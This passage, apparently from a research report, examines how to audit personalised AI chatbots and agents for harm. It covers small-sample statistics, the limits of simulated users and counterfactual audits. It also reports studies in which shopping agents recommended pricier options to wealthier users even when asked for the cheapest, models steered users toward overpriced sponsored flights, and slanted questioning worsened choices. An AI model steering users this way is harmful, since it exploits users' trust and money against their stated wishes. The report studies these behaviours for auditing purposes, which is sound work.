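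But each percentage is based on only ten conversations. If three of them go badly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

When a developer tests many groups with only a few conversations each, the highest measured harm rate is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose 20 groups all have a true harm rate of 10%, and the developer tests each with ten conversations. There is a 77% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 30% or more. Before publishing the worst result, the developer should test that group again with new conversations.

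Researchers can also look at the largest changes in opinion without dividing people into subgroups. They still need a control group, because some people's answers change a lot by chance. If first and final ratings had a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 25, about one person in 50 would raise their rating by 23 points or more without any persuasion.

This method is good at finding rare but very large effects. If a chatbot moved one person in 50 by 80 points, a trial with 400 people per group would find about eight changes of more than 50 points among those who talked to it and almost none in the control group. If the chatbot moved the same share of people by only 10 points, ordinary variation would mostly hide the effect.

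### Simulated users

Researchers can observe individual effects directly in users simulated by language models, because they can run the same case again without the message. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) compared each of 40 simulated shopping cases under neutral questions and under questions designed to favour a sponsored product. The slanted questions led to a worse choice in 12 cases, a better choice in none and the same choice in 28. No trial with human shoppers could produce such a count, but the count is useful only if people would react as the simulated shoppers did.

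Simulated users predict broad averages much better than they predict individuals. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants and rank the same four AI models. The models' overall scores from these simulations correlated at 0.98 or higher with their scores from real people, though comparing only four models was not a demanding test. GPT-4o identified a person's favourite model 40% of the time when it could read that person's conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing.

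Giving the simulator much more information about a person improves its accuracy only a little. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built simulations of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the simulations with the people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's was about 0.20. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1, the simulations scored 0.748, barely better than the 0.734 scored by a model given no information about the person.

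The simulated answers varied less than the real ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they tended to show too much knowledge and rationality. They were also less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education. Researchers who used these simulations to look for a susceptible minority would therefore tend to miss such people.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, found a similar problem with persuasion. They asked 391 people for their opinions before and after reading Reddit comments, then had six language models simulate each person. The simulated people changed their opinions more often than the real ones did, but by smaller amounts. A simulation with this bias could make a large effect on a few people look like a small effect on many. Giving the models each person's initial opinion was essential, but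 adding personality and demographic details did not consistently improve the simulations.

Simulators may also misjudge which messages work. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, asked eight models whether particular replies on Reddit had changed the original poster's mind. The models' answers agreed only slightly with the posters' own reports, and the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals. They might therefore underestimate the effect of a chatbot's remarks about families left with debts. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulated users too cooperative and lacking realistic frustration.

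Newer models may do better, but Peng and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Pro and still found modest performance at best.

Simulated users are more useful for testing how a chatbot behaves. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) based its simulated users on 40 published sources about people whose delusions had developed or grown stronger while they used chatbots. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six reasons for talking to a chatbot, and tested nine chatbots with the resulting 30 profiles. It describes the profiles as stress tests, not as copies of real patients. A dangerous reply to such a profile is good evidence that the chatbot can respond dangerously, but it is not good evidence of how many people will receive such a reply or what they will do next.

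### Comparing what a system tells different people

Auditors can find out whether a system treats people differently more easily than whether it harms them. An auditor can make the same request twice, change one fact about the user, and compare the replies. Resetting the chatbot between requests lets the auditor observe its response under both conditions, which is not possible with a customer, who cannot be reset.

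In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) used this method on AI agents that shop for users. They created 32 fictional users by combining two levels each of wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each user made the same requests for flights, health insurance and graduate programmes, and each agent chose from the same 200 options. The researchers then subtracted the average price recommended to poorer users from the average recommended to wealthier ones.

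Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gaps, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. Hiding financial information from the agents mostly removed the gaps, but hiding other facts, such as employment, usually did not and sometimes widened them.

Wealthier people may want a more comfortable seat, so a gap like this does not show that anyone was harmed. The researchers therefore also had users ask for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthier users and $128 to poorer ones. This is much better evidence of a fault, because the agent failed to do what the user asked. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap shrank to about $20.

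Sponsorship can create a different conflict. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, told 23 models to favour certain airlines, whose flights cost nearly twice as much as the alternatives. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users with high socio-economic status and 48.6% of those with low status. An auditor who looked only at the difference would conclude that the models treated wealthier users worse, and would miss that recommending an overpriced flight to almost half of poorer users is also a problem. That problem would remain if the two percentages were equal.

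Audits that compare the replies different users receive can find differences that harm nobody and miss harm to people who receive the same reply. They also miss differences caused by facts about the user that auditors don't think to test. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) changes a fictional user's location, age or gender one at a time. Automation makes it easier to test many such facts, but an auditor would still have to think of including one like a recent hospital stay.

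Auditors should also test the product that customers use. Researchers often send questions to a model through a programming interface, which may lack the memory and instructions of the consumer version. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that results from the programming interface may not hold for the consumer version.

### Monitoring after release

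Real users' accounts contain histories that an auditor would struggle to invent. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 questions into their own accounts and send back the answers. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time when they had no information about the user, but 35% of the time in people's own accounts. The answers varied more in real accounts for all nine questions that asked for recommendations.

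The study shows that real users receive different answers, but it does not show how those answers affected them. Wang and colleagues want developers to give researchers anonymised or realistic synthetic user profiles and to explain how personalisation works, so that outsiders can run more realistic tests.

Developers can also follow what happens to users after a conversation. A lender could record how many customers cancelled their insurance, complained, or later had a claim refused. These records cover decisions made with real money, but they lack a control group. If customers who mentioned an illness bought more insurance, the chatbot might have frightened them, or they might have wanted insurance anyway.

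The lender could create a control group by randomly switching off the chatbot's use of personal information for a small share of customers. A service with hundreds of millions of users could put 245,000 people in each group, enough to detect an average effect as small as 0.2 points. It would still have to work out which people account for that average, but it would have enough data to find a subgroup that seems more affected and check the finding on new customers. The companies best placed to run such trials may have little reason to publish the results.

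Individual data also threatens privacy, as a trader's records of conversations would. Removing names may not be enough, because tailored replies can reveal something about the person who received them. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) examines how an attacker could use an AI agent's choices to work out what information it holds about a user. The differences in behaviour that expose this information are often the ones that make personalisation useful, and an auditor would need them as evidence. Researchers could publish results only for large groups, but the averages could then once again hide a small number of badly affected people.
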